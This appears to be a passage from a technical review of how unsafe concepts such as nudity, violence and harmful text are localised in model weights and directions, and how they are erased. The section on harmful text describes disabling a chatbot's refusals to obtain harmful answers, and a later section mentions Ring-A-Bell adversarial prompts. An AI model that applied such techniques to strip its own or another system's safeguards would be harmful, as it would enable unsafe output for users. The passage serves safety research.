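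Li and colleagues' control experiment gives another reason for caution. CeFlune erases a concept by retraining selected modules, so the team also tried retraining the same number of randomly chosen ones. Across six concepts, the concept was absent from 97% of pictures after they retrained the selected modules, 67% after they retrained random ones, and 14% with the unmodified model. The selection clearly helps, but retraining almost any handful of modules suppresses a concept considerably. Retraining a module seems to suppress a concept mainly because the module has enough weights to interfere with it, and less because the concept is stored there.

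Setting the selected modules to zero gives better evidence for shared parameters. The average CLIP score on ordinary captions was 25.75 for the unmodified model, 24.57 after retraining and 21.47 after zeroing. The modules evidently serve general purposes, so deleting them damages pictures unrelated to the concept. Li and colleagues conclude from the overlaps that pruning shared modules indiscriminately could affect several concepts, so they prefer to retrain them.

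They also erased five concepts at once, including nudity. Nudity was absent from 94% of the pictures when they erased it alone, but from only 65% when they erased all five. The rate for churches fell from 88% to 67%, while the rates for the other three concepts stayed at about 90% or above. Competition for shared modules could produce this pattern. But the weaker erasure may instead be due to the training method, which averaged the five objectives and so reduced the weight on each to a fifth.

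### Shared weights for harmful text

The strongest evidence that different kinds of unsafe content share weights comes from language models, where researchers have compared individual weights and tested the effect of deleting them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies what allows a chatbot to answer a harmful request once someone has bypassed its refusals.

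They start with harmful prompts and harmful answers, which they obtain from a copy of the model whose refusals they have disabled. The loss L measures how unlikely the model finds such an answer:

L = −log p(answer | prompt)

Each weight W then gets the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting W to zero changes the loss by approximately −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Deleting a weight with a positive score should have the opposite effect, so the method leaves that weight unchanged.

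ConceptPrune's score measures how much signal passes through a weight, but not whether that signal helps produce nudity or suppress it.

Orgad and colleagues also score the weights on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers from which they use a version without safety-related prompts. This time they ignore the sign, because they want to protect any weight with a large influence on benign tasks. They then subtract one set from the other:

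pruned set = top weights for harmful answers − top weights for benign answers

The result is about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

One test gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening words of a compliant answer and let it continue. Deleting these weights reduced the harmfulness of its answers from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar sizes changed almost nothing. Deleting the next-ranked weights also reduced harmfulness, but by less.

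#### From one kind of harm to another

The team then selected weights using only one category of harm and tested the model on a different one. The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. They removed calibration prompts that belonged to both categories. For example, they did not use a request for malware that steals personal data to select the malware weights if the test was on privacy. They ran a pairing only if at least 50 calibration prompts were left.

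Orgad and colleagues found that deleting the weights for one kind of harm also reduced the other in almost all the pairs they tried. Deleting the weights for malware, for example, substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. They also compared the weight sets layer by layer in three models. The sets for different kinds of harm consistently overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

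Orgad and colleagues excluded the weights that mattered most for benign tasks, and different kinds of harm still shared some of the weights that were left. This seriously weakens the argument that neurons are separate and any overlap comes from large, general-purpose weights.

The comparison with trivia is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the benign weights already makes a low overlap with a benign task more likely. Trivia answers are also short, while an answer explaining how to write malware or hurt someone is usually a long set of instructions. Some of the weights that different harms share may help write such instructions. The Alpaca subtraction should remove many of these weights, but harmless instructions in the same format, such as how to repair a lock, would be a better control than trivia.

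The authors also note that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that kept only those weights would not work at all. Most of the weights a model uses to write about malware are ones it uses for writing in general, and the same must be true of drawing violence. The pruned set contains only the weights that remained after the researchers subtracted others, so its contents depend on what they chose to subtract.

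#### Low overlap without independence

Another experiment in the same study shows why even a very small overlap wouldn't prove that violence and nudity use separate neurons. Orgad and colleagues located the weights for four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why the request is harmful, and detecting that it is. The Jaccard overlap between any two weight sets was below 0.033. Yet deleting the refusal weights from Llama lowered the quality of its explanations from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 5. The researchers suggest that some weights important for explanation also help with refusal but don't rank high enough to enter the refusal set. So the problem of a neuron falling just below the cut-off can occur in a real network.

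Jaccard overlap can also mislead when the sets differ greatly in size. The team disabled refusals with two methods, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. They describe the 0.02% overlap between the two sets of deleted weights in Llama as near zero. But if that is a Jaccard overlap, it could not have exceeded 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. A value of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger. A small nudity mask and a large violence mask could look almost disjoint for the same reason.

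### Would an image model show the same pattern?

Orgad and colleagues think the separation between harmful and benign weights comes largely from alignment training, which teaches a language model to refuse unsafe requests, among other things. For each model, they deleted different numbers of weights and recorded the largest fall in harmfulness among the deletions that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 0.05. For the last column of the table, they also disabled the model's refusals, so that more frequent refusals couldn't explain a fall in harmfulness.

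| Model | Fall in harmfulness | Fall with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 47.5% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no explicit safety training | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base model | 37.1% | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after learning from example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |

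(Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one.)

The OLMo results are the most useful because they follow one model through its training. After the model had learned from example answers, most of the apparent separation depended on refusals. After preference training, the separation remained without them. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled experiment, since each stage changes more than the model's handling of harmful requests. The base versions of Qwen also separated well, losing over 93% of their harmfulness. The team attributes this to the fact that these models already refused many requests and their initial training had probably included alignment data.

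Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no refusal training, and any filter that blocks unsafe images works outside its denoiser. If we take the analogy with language models literally, Stable Diffusion should resemble the base models, and its weights for unsafe images should be hard to separate from its weights for ordinary ones.

For nudity, that prediction seems to be wrong. ConceptPrune and Yang and colleagues' weight mask both removed most of the nudity with little or no rise in FID. We can't directly compare the damage in the two kinds of model, because one was measured by trivia accuracy and the other by FID. But a small deletion can evidently remove nudity from a diffusion model that has had no refusal training, with only modest damage to its other output.

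One likely reason is that nudity and harmfulness are different kinds of concept. Nudity is visible, and captions contain words associated with it. An answer is harmful because of what somebody could do with it, and it may use the same vocabulary as a chemistry lesson or a crime novel. The physical harm category, for example, covers requests for help with hurting people, which is quite different from drawing a wound.

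#### What the harms have in common

Alignment training could also explain why different harms share weights. Malware and adult content have little in common, but chatbots learn to refuse requests for both. The deleted weights seem to correspond to what the model has learned to refuse. After the deletion, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%, and Orgad and colleagues attribute this to models learning to refuse many financial requests.

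Stable Diffusion had no comparable training. The captions it learned from don't sort pictures into safe and unsafe. "Unsafe" is a category from content policies, and there is no obvious reason for a model trained only to remove noise to represent a nude and a stabbing as two examples of it. If refusal training created the shared weights in language models, we should expect less sharing between violence and nudity in a diffusion model. Orgad and colleagues measured the overlap between harms only in aligned models, so we don't know whether the harms already shared these weights in the base models.

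Model size may matter too. Among the Qwen chat models, harmful answers could not be separated from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They could be separated in the 7-billion version, but with a significant loss of general ability, and the 14- and 32-billion versions did best. According to the paper, harmful capabilities also become more shared as models grow. Li and colleagues' percentages imply that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 1.07 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest of these models. If the same pattern held, its unsafe concepts would be hard to separate from ordinary pictures but might share less with each other. This extrapolation is speculative because the trend comes from one family of language models.

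Violence and nudity could share weights because both involve bodies, even if the model has no general category of unsafe pictures. Whether those weights count towards the overlap depends on the benign set used for the subtraction. If it consists of ordinary captions about food, streets and animals, weights for drawing limbs and skin may survive the subtraction and appear in both masks. If it consists of clothed people standing peacefully, many of those weights will be removed from the masks, and the overlap will shrink although the network hasn't changed. Both results would be correct, but a developer who wants to keep pictures of people intact should care more about the second, because neither deletion should touch the weights for drawing people.

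Safety training could change the answer for newer image models. Kumar and colleagues used a score that runs in a single direction from unsafe to safe. Training a model against a score like this gives violence and nudity something in common that the original training did not require the model to learn. Refusal training may have done the same for malware and adult content. An overlap found in a safety-trained model might come from the safety training, so it would be weak evidence about Stable Diffusion 1.4.

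## The case for separate directions across the same neurons

Yang and colleagues learned a mask over weights because they suspected that each neuron had several functions. If they were right, a search for the neurons that encode violence will keep finding neurons that also encode nudity. The two concepts could still be separable if each has its own direction, meaning a pattern of activation across those shared neurons.

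### Superposition

An image model has to draw far more kinds of things than any one layer has neurons, so it may well rely on superposition, representing concepts as directions that are not quite perpendicular.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only the second concept is present, its measurement is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so a layer that ignores negative values detects only the second concept. If the second and third concepts are both present, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works well only when few concepts occur together.

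Larger layers have much more room for separate directions. In a layer of 1,280 neurons, a width that occurs in Stable Diffusion's denoiser, two random directions of length one typically have a dot product of about 1/√1280, or 0.028. Each concept in the picture then disturbs the measurement of any other by about 3%. Thirty other concepts at once would typically disturb it by about √30 × 0.028, or 15%.

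Most neurons in such a layer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts. The neuron masks for two concepts may therefore overlap even if the concepts are unrelated.

### Two concepts in two neurons

The earlier example of perpendicular directions in two neurons needs no crowding at all. Scaled to length one, the directions are n = (1, 1)/√2 for nudity and v = (1, −1)/√2 for violence. A picture with an amount a of nudity and an amount b of violence produces the activations

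h = a·n + b·v = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

The two neuron masks are identical (their Jaccard overlap is 1), but a later layer can still measure either concept exactly, because n·h = a and v·h = b.

A developer who wants to remove nudity could delete neuron 1. Alternatively, they could project out the nudity direction, which means measuring the nudity and subtracting that much of the pattern:

h′ = h − (n·h)·n = b·v

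The table gives the later layer's measurements of nudity and violence, in that order.

| Picture | Original | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted | Nudity projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity only | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Violence only | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

If a picture contains only one of the concepts, deleting either neuron halves the correct measurement and adds a false measurement of the other concept. With neuron 2 deleted, the next layer receives the same values for a nude as for a stabbing. For the picture with both concepts, deleting neuron 1 removes both measurements, while deleting neuron 2 changes neither. Projecting out the nudity direction removes the nudity measurement from all three pictures and leaves the violence measurement unchanged.

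Replacing W₂ with W₂ − (W₂n)nᵀ makes the projection permanent, with the same effect as projecting nudity out of h every time. Suppose one output has weights (1.41, 0), so that it equals a + b, the total of nudity and violence. The edit changes these weights to (0.71, −0.71), so that the output equals b, violence alone. A method such as ConceptPrune could not make this change, because it only sets weights to zero and this edit changes a zero weight to −0.71.

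Pruning would work on an output with weights (0.71, 0.71), because that output measures only nudity, so pruning can remove both weights. If every output measured only one concept, the two concepts would share all their neurons but no weights. The case for separate directions differs in practice from the case for separate weights only where outputs mix the concepts.

Projecting out nudity affects the violence measurement least when the two directions are perpendicular. If n and v are unit vectors for nudity and violence, and n·v = c, the projection leaves 1 − c² of the violence measurement. That is 91% when c is 0.3 but only half when c is 0.71. The neuron overlap can be 1 in all of these cases, so we can't infer c from it.

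### Measuring overlap between sets of directions

A concept as loose as violence probably needs more than one direction. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure for comparing two sets of directions. The measure is used in an erasure method that trains small add-on layers, called adapters, to detect when the adapters for two concepts would make the same change twice.

The method first runs 500 prompts about a concept through the unmodified denoiser and records the activations at every place in the picture. It gives more weight to prompts whose CLIP embedding is closer to the concept's name. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most, and the method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. If the columns of V_m and V_n hold the directions for concepts m and n, the overlap is

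O = ‖V_mᵀV_n‖² / min(K_m, K_n)

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every direction of one concept and every direction of the other, which equals the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix V_mᵀV_n. K_m and K_n are the numbers of directions for the two concepts. The result ranges from 0, when every direction of one concept is perpendicular to every direction of the other, to 1, when the smaller set lies inside the space that the larger one spans.

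With one direction each, O is c², so the two-neuron example has an overlap of 0 by this measure and 1 by the Jaccard measure. With more directions, different situations can give the same O. If nudity and violence each have two directions and share one exactly, O is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they share none but each nudity direction lies at 45 degrees to one violence direction and at right angles to the other.

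Dividing by the smaller number also hides an asymmetry. Suppose nudity has two directions, both inside violence's twelve-dimensional space. The overlap is then 1. Projecting out the violence space would remove both nudity directions, but projecting out the nudity directions would leave ten of violence's twelve dimensions.

Gong and colleagues report no overlap values for any pair of concepts, and they erase nudity but not violence. They calculate that a K-dimensional space captures, on average, a share K/C of a random activation, where C is the number of channels. Two random spaces would therefore have an overlap of about max(K_m, K_n)/C. If each space has ten directions in a layer with 1,280 channels, that overlap is about 0.008, so even an overlap of 0.1 between violence and nudity would be far above chance.

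Such an overlap might still have little to do with either concept. The calculation subtracts the average activation before looking for directions, so anything constant across all the nude pictures drops out. Bare skin remains because it covers only part of each picture, but hair, walls and sky remain for the same reason. Since the method uses no reference prompts about clothed people, the directions it finds may mostly describe how pictures of people vary. In the team's own rank analysis of a celebrity, Ariana Grande, the method needed only 6 to 12 directions per layer, but the team cautions that needing so few doesn't show that the directions are specific to the target.

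The erasure results are better evidence that the choice of directions matters. Four versions of the method each reduced the rate of nudity from 62.7% in the unmodified model to zero, but they differed in how much else they damaged.

| Version | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.38 | 19.27 |
| Ordinary principal components, without prompt weighting | 22.84 | 25.69 |
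| No penalty for changes outside the nudity directions | 21.30 | 28.30 |
| Adapters always fully available, without the activation test | 22.15 | 27.50 |

(The unmodified model's CLIP score was 26.73.)

Confining the change to particular directions protected ordinary pictures, and the prompt-weighted directions did so better than the unweighted ones. Any constraint on the adapters might have helped a little, so testing random directions would have been a useful further control.

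### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Principal components have to be perpendicular, so they cannot recover a set of directions in superposition. Researchers use sparse autoencoders for that. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature values z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec·z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset b to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖², with an extra term that reactivates features that have stopped responding. No one specifies the concepts in advance. Each column of W_dec is a direction across the original neurons, and the matching entry of z is that direction's weight in the reconstruction x̂.

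In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two autoencoders on activations from the denoiser's cross-attention blocks, collected at all 50 denoising steps. The denoiser has 1,280 activations at each of 16 × 16 positions in the image, and each autoencoder describes them with 20,480 features, about 32 of which are active at a time.

To choose the features for a concept, the method compares each feature's share of the total activity with and without the concept:

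score = μ_c(i)/Σμ_c(j) − μ_other(i)/Σμ_other(j)

Here μ_c(i) is the average value of feature i on prompts with the concept, and μ_other(i) is its average on prompts without it. A feature that supplies 8% of the activity on pictures of cats and 1% on everything else scores 0.07. The program computes the scores separately for every denoising step and selects the features that score above a very high threshold. It selects one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 per step for an object.

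During generation, wherever a selected feature exceeds its usual average, the method multiplies the feature's value by its average on the concept and by a negative number. If the value is 2, the average is 1.5 and the multiplier is −1, the new value is −3, whereas projection would reduce it only to zero. For cats, the multiplier is −30. The method then rebuilds the activations and adds back the part the autoencoder did not reconstruct, which is 18% to 20% of the variance.

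The January 2025 experiments covered 50 styles and 20 objects, not nudity or violence. After a style was erased, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of the pictures meant to show it, but recognised other styles in 98.7% of theirs and the objects in 98.1%. Objects were harder to erase, as the classifier failed to recognise the erased object in 84.2% of pictures, while it recognised the other objects in 90.1% and the styles in only 76.8%. The benchmark's creators had fine-tuned this copy of Stable Diffusion on these styles and objects, which may have made them unusually distinct.

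One of the objects is "human", and its threshold selects only one or two features per step. An autoencoder might represent a person with one feature, bare skin with another and blood with a third. Violence and nudity would then have separate features, even though every nude image and most images of fights would also activate the person feature.

These results show that one direction can control one concept in the denoiser. They don't show that directions for different concepts use the same neurons, which the position also claims. A column of W_dec could have nearly all its weight on one neuron, in which case the autoencoder would have found a specialised neuron. One can check this by computing (Σd²)²/Σd⁴ over the column's entries d, which gives 1 for a direction on a single neuron and 2 for a direction split equally between two. Cywiński and Deja don't report how widely their directions are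 spread across neurons.

### Nudity and violence in the text embedding

Two studies have used autoencoders on both nudity and violence, but they applied them to the text encoder.

The single "neuron" in *A Single Neuron Works* is feature 2755 of an autoencoder with 3,072 features, trained on the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. That layer has 768 neurons, and the feature is a direction across them.

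The method finds the nudity feature using 100 pairs of prompts written by a language model, such as "a photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". It keeps only features that are active on the prompts with nudity and never active on those without it, then ranks them by how often they are active multiplied by their average value. To erase nudity, it takes the top feature's value on a list of words for nudity and scales it by a chosen strength. It then subtracts that same amount of the feature's direction from the embedding of every prompt, whether the prompt asks for a nude or a landscape.

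Using one feature reduced detections of exposed body parts on I2P from 646 to 25. Using the top 10 reduced them to 23, and using the top 20 reduced them to 17, so a single direction accounted for almost all of the reduction.

Chavhan and colleagues reduced nudity by only 9.1% when they pruned weights in the text encoder. Subtracting a direction evidently works in the text encoder, where deleting a few weights does not. We would expect this if nudity were spread over many of the encoder's neurons, but the two interventions also differ greatly in strength.

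The second study uses many features at once. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained a similar autoencoder on the tenth layer of the same text encoder. They pass a list of words for the concept through it, rebuild an embedding from all the active features, and add a negative multiple of the result to the user's prompt:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

Here ENC(x_C) is the list of feature values for the concept words, and λ is the strength, which was −0.5 in the best setting for nudity. On ordinary I2P prompts, this cut the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%.

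Kim and Ghadiyaram took their violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack that searches for wordings that produce unsafe content. The fairest comparison for their violence results is therefore their Ring-A-Bell results for nudity. The other study used I2P for both concepts.

| Study | Prompts | Unmodified model | After steering | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Single Neuron Works* | I2P, nudity | 17.8% | 1.5% | 92% |
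| *A Single Neuron Works* | I2P, violence | 40.1% | 17.7% | 56% |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 88.1% | 7.0% | 92% |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Ring-A-Bell, violence | 99.6% | 43.7% | 56% |

The exact agreement is a coincidence, but both methods clearly worked better on nudity. False positives from Q16, the first study's violence detector, could account for many of the remaining 17.7% and so for some of that study's gap, but they can't explain the 43.7% in the second study.

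A more likely reason is that violence needs several directions. *A Single Neuron Works* defines violence by the words "violence, blood, bleeding", and all five of its printed example pairs for violence add blood to a scene, such as a bleeding man, a bloody knife or bloody bandages. It treats guns and knives as separate concepts with their own features. Its "violence" feature is probably closer to a blood feature, and might barely activate on a prompt about a strangling or a bombed street.

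"Naked" and "bleeding" are different words, so a text encoder very likely gives them different embeddings. The denoiser could still use the same neurons, or even the same directions, to draw nudity and bleeding. Both teams also trained their autoencoders on I2P prompts, the source of much of their test data.

### Does the autoencoder create the separation?

An autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, so training favours specialised features that can describe each input in small numbers. A sceptic can object that it would produce a separate "nudity" feature whether or not the diffusion model has one.

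The two-neuron example shows how this might happen. Suppose nude pictures produce the activations (1, 1) and violent ones (1, −1). If the autoencoder can use only one feature per picture, it can reconstruct both perfectly with one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), so the concepts share no features. If it can use two, it can reconstruct them equally well with a feature along (1, 0), active for both kinds of picture, and two more along (0, 1) and (0, −1). Nudity and violence then share one of three features, an overlap of 1/3, even though the network is the same and only the limit on active features has changed.

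Some of the results support the sceptic. Cywiński and Deja labelled each picture by finding the five others with the most similar values on a few features. The selected features worked well, but the same number of randomly chosen features also identified objects much more often than chance, so information about an object is not confined to its own features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) similarly argues that training without labels can spread one concept over several features, and it uses supervised training to tie concepts to features more firmly. That may be a good way to erase concepts, but a separation produced by supervision is even weaker evidence about the denoiser.

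The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only 25 of the 50 styles, the method erased those styles in 99.8% of pictures but the unseen styles in only 51.0%. While the method was erasing unseen styles, the classifier recognised the other styles in 67.4% of their pictures. An autoencoder trained on many nude prompts and few violent ones might therefore find a clean direction for nudity and a poor one for violence, even if the denoiser represented both equally well.

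A defender can reply that the features are trained only to reconstruct activations, without regard to what appears in the picture. If turning a feature down removes a concept and little else, the direction has a real effect on the model. Cywiński and Deja also gave the model an empty prompt and turned up the top features for a style, and the pictures took on that style. Features for an object were active in the parts of the picture that contained it, whatever the style. An arbitrary way of dividing up the activations would be unlikely to produce these results.

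The defence is stronger for some features than for others, and it does not establish that the autoencoder's features are the units the network uses. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that erasure in diffusion models was significantly cleaner when they used features to detect a concept and then replaced it than when they steered with the features directly. A feature can therefore indicate nudity reliably without being a good way to control it.

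The objection mostly doesn't apply to the results of Kim and Ghadiyaram, who tried autoencoders with between 3,072 and 49,152 features and found that the remaining nudity stayed between 0.36% and 0.53%. This consistency is weak evidence that the features are robust, because the method adds together all the active features for the concept words, and a good autoencoder will rebuild roughly the embedding it started with. The method is then close to subtracting the embedding of "naked, nude, bare" from the prompt, which needs no autoencoder. Its success supports the existence of a nudity direction in the text embedding but provides little evidence about individual features.

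The best reply is to find directions without a sparse autoencoder. GRACE does this with principal components. SDID, which Kim and Ghadiyaram include in their comparison, learns a concept's direction in the denoiser's bottleneck, the narrowest part of the U-Net, from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. It reduced nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 3.8%, so a direction in the denoiser can suppress most of the nudity that ordinary prompts produce. It didn't help against Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, which produced nudity in 93.7% of pictures with SDID and 88.1% with the unmodified model. These prompts apparently produce nudity in some way that this one direction doesn't control.

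## Does localisation find the same parameters twice?

Comparing a nudity mask with a violence mask makes sense only if recomputing each mask gives much the same result. Suppose nudity depends on 200 interchangeable weights, and a localisation procedure picks 100 of them roughly at random on each run. Two nudity masks would share about 50 of the 150 weights they cover between them, an overlap of 0.33. If violence depended on the same 200 weights, a nudity mask and a violence mask would also overlap by about 0.33, and the two concepts would wrongly appear largely separate.

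Researchers have studied this problem most closely for memorisation, where a model reproduces particular training images. Memorised images are convenient to test because a program can compare each output with the original. Three studies use 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion copy its training data. Some produce verbatim copies, which match the original almost pixel for pixel, and others produce template copies, which repeat an object or a background and vary the rest.

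### Images traced to a few neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) traced memorised images to individual neurons. They searched seven of the value layers in cross-attention, which carry information from the prompt into the picture, and treated each output of a layer as a neuron.

The NeMo method uses a quick test for whether the model is copying. The first denoising step normally depends heavily on the starting noise, but with a memorised prompt the model moves toward the same image whatever the noise. NeMo therefore runs one step from several random starts, subtracts the starting noise from each prediction, and measures how similar the results are. It counts the prompt as memorised if the highest similarity between any two results is above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

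The search for neurons has two stages. The first looks for unusual activity:

z = (a − μ) / σ

a is the size of the neuron's activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a on ordinary prompts. A neuron that averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a z of 6 if it reaches 0.50. NeMo silences every neuron whose z is above 5 or below −5. If the model is still copying, NeMo lowers the threshold by 0.25 and repeats the step. It also silences the most active neurons in each layer, because a neuron that varies a lot on ordinary prompts may never have an unusual z.

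The second stage switches the candidate neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. If the copying doesn't return, this stage removes those neurons from the set. This reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts, and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

A single neuron remained for 28 of the verbatim prompts, and five or fewer remained for two-thirds of all verbatim prompts. Silencing the selected neurons cut the typical similarity between the generated image and the original from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where identical images score 1. Silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80, so the selected neurons clearly matter for these prompts.

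The neurons NeMo finds may not be the only ones that matter. Suppose the model copies an image only when neurons A and B are both active, so silencing either one prevents the copying. Both start as candidates, and NeMo tests each by reactivating it. If it tests A first, the copying doesn't return because B is still silent, so NeMo drops A. It then tests B, the copying returns, and it keeps B. Testing in the opposite order would keep A instead. Two runs on the same image and network could therefore produce masks with no overlap, even though each mask fully prevents the copying.

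Hintersdorf and colleagues warn that the neurons only trigger the copying, and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. Some of the neurons are also involved in copying more than one image. Two neurons in the first value layer account for 17% of the verbatim prompts, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A search that starts from one photograph can evidently end at a neuron for people in general, and images of nudity and violence might share such a neuron.

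The paper suggests adapting NeMo to find the neurons for whole concepts, and names violence and nudity as examples. It did not try this.

### One region for many images

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that masks for different images had much in common, which we might not expect if each image had its own few neurons. Three of the five researchers had also worked on ConceptPrune, but this result concerns another part of the network. They drew ten sets of ten memorised prompts and computed a mask for each set, selecting weights in the second feed-forward matrix by ConceptPrune's rule, with a cut-off of 1% per row and an empty prompt as the reference.

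Each mask covered less than 1% of the weights, as the cut-off guarantees. The paper describes the overlap between masks as high at every denoising step and especially high in certain layers near the start and end of the U-Net, though it plots the values without stating them. The result held for sets of up to 50 prompts and in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Deleting the weights in any one of the ten masks also reduced copying on prompts outside the set that produced it. Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorised images share a small set of weights, which they call a compact "subspace".

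Chance can't explain the overlap, since two unrelated masks of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.005. But large, general-purpose weights could explain it, since an empty prompt does little to filter them out. The team also started every run from a fixed random seed, which may have made the activations more alike. The paper doesn't report masks computed from ordinary captions, which would have been the obvious control. If those overlapped with the memorisation masks just as much, the shared region would have little to do with memorisation.

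The two 2024 results are compatible because each image might have its own trigger in the value layers, while the feed-forward layers that produce the copy use weights common to many images. This leaves open whether either set of weights stores the image.

### One image, many masks

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) later challenged the NeMo paper's conclusions. All five NeMo authors worked on it, with Kowalczuk as a new co-author. It showed that inputs other than the original prompt can still recover memorised images after either kind of pruning, so the images remain in the model. It also gave three reasons to think that memorisation isn't local at all.

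The team first examined the inputs by searching for triggers, which are text embeddings that make the model reproduce a given image, whether or not they correspond to any words. For one memorised image, all 100 searches from random starting points found a trigger. The triggers were spread throughout the embedding space and were, on average, further apart than the starting points. Starting from the embeddings of 100 unrelated captions gave a similar result.

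The team found that a long enough search will make the model produce any picture, memorised or not, but that this takes about ten times as long as the searches they allowed. Within their limit, images that the model hadn't memorised almost never appeared.

The second reason is that different triggers for the same image produce different activations. The team compared 100 triggers for one image with 100 prompts for different memorised images, using the same starting noise. For each group, it measured the average distance between activations at the first denoising step. The distances were about the same in both groups, though slightly smaller for the single-image triggers in the feed-forward layers.

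For NeMo's layers, this adds little to the first reason, because a value layer multiplies the text embedding by a fixed matrix and never receives the picture. Embeddings that lie far apart will therefore usually produce activations that lie far apart. The feed-forward layers are a better test because they do process the picture, but at the first step the picture is still almost pure noise. When the team extended the comparison to the rest of the U-Net, the activations for one image still varied a lot. But in the layers that work most directly on the picture, activations differed clearly more between images than between triggers for the same image, so there is some consistency where we would most expect it.

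Kowalczuk and colleagues computed a mask for each trigger and measured the Jaccard overlap between each pair of masks in each layer. They call the average overlap across all pairs "weight agreement".

- With the feed-forward method of Chavhan's team, the agreement was below 0.6 in most layers.
- With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the others.

NeMo's high figures are less meaningful than they look, because it selected nothing in three of the seven layers and the team counted two empty masks as perfect agreement. Most of the weights it did select were in the first layer, so 0.6 is the more informative figure.

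An agreement of 0.6 is not low in itself, since two masks of 100 weights reach it if they share 75. The more damaging finding is that masks for *different* images agreed about as well, so what these methods find consistently isn't specific to the image.

This fits the heavy overlap between sets of memorised prompts that Chavhan's team had reported two years earlier. Chavhan's team took the overlap as evidence of a region for memorisation, while the later team took it as evidence that localisation fails. Both comparisons involve only memorised images, so neither can rule out that the shared weights are ones the model uses for almost any prompt.

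Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that the two pruning methods identify inconsistent weights for the same image. This is partly due to the methods' design, since one searches value layers and the other feed-forward layers, so their masks can't share a weight. We can still compare how the weights are distributed over the depth of the network. NeMo found them in only four of its seven layers, while the other method found them at every depth the team examined.

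Another experiment enlarged the feed-forward masks from 1% to 10% of the weights in each row. Deleting these weights removed nearly all the memorised images, which the smaller masks had failed to do. But it also worsened FID on ordinary captions from 16.9 to 37.3, and pictures for reworded versions of the memorised prompts got much worse. The team's explanation is that the deleted weights also encode things shown in the memorised images, such as a woman.

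#### What an unstable mask would tell us

An unstable mask would weaken the case for separate neurons, but not necessarily the case for separate directions. Suppose a concept raises each of 1,000 neurons by 1, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.1. The ten neurons with the highest measurements will be the ten with the largest positive errors, so two runs will usually have none of their top ten in common. The two measured directions will still be almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, because the errors are small compared with the concept's effect.

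For memorised images, all 100 triggers could still shift the activations in the same direction, even though the activations are far apart. The distances could come mostly from much larger differences that don't affect the picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured total distances and didn't look for a common direction.

### Changing only the starting noise

The memorisation study changed the trigger from run to run. Li and colleagues, whose method CeFlune selects whole modules, ran a less demanding test with an ordinary concept. They kept the prompt "parachute" fixed and changed only how many random starting points they averaged over. They added the points in three different orders and used the mask from all 60 as the reference.

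| Starting points used | Average overlap with the 60-point mask |
|---|---|
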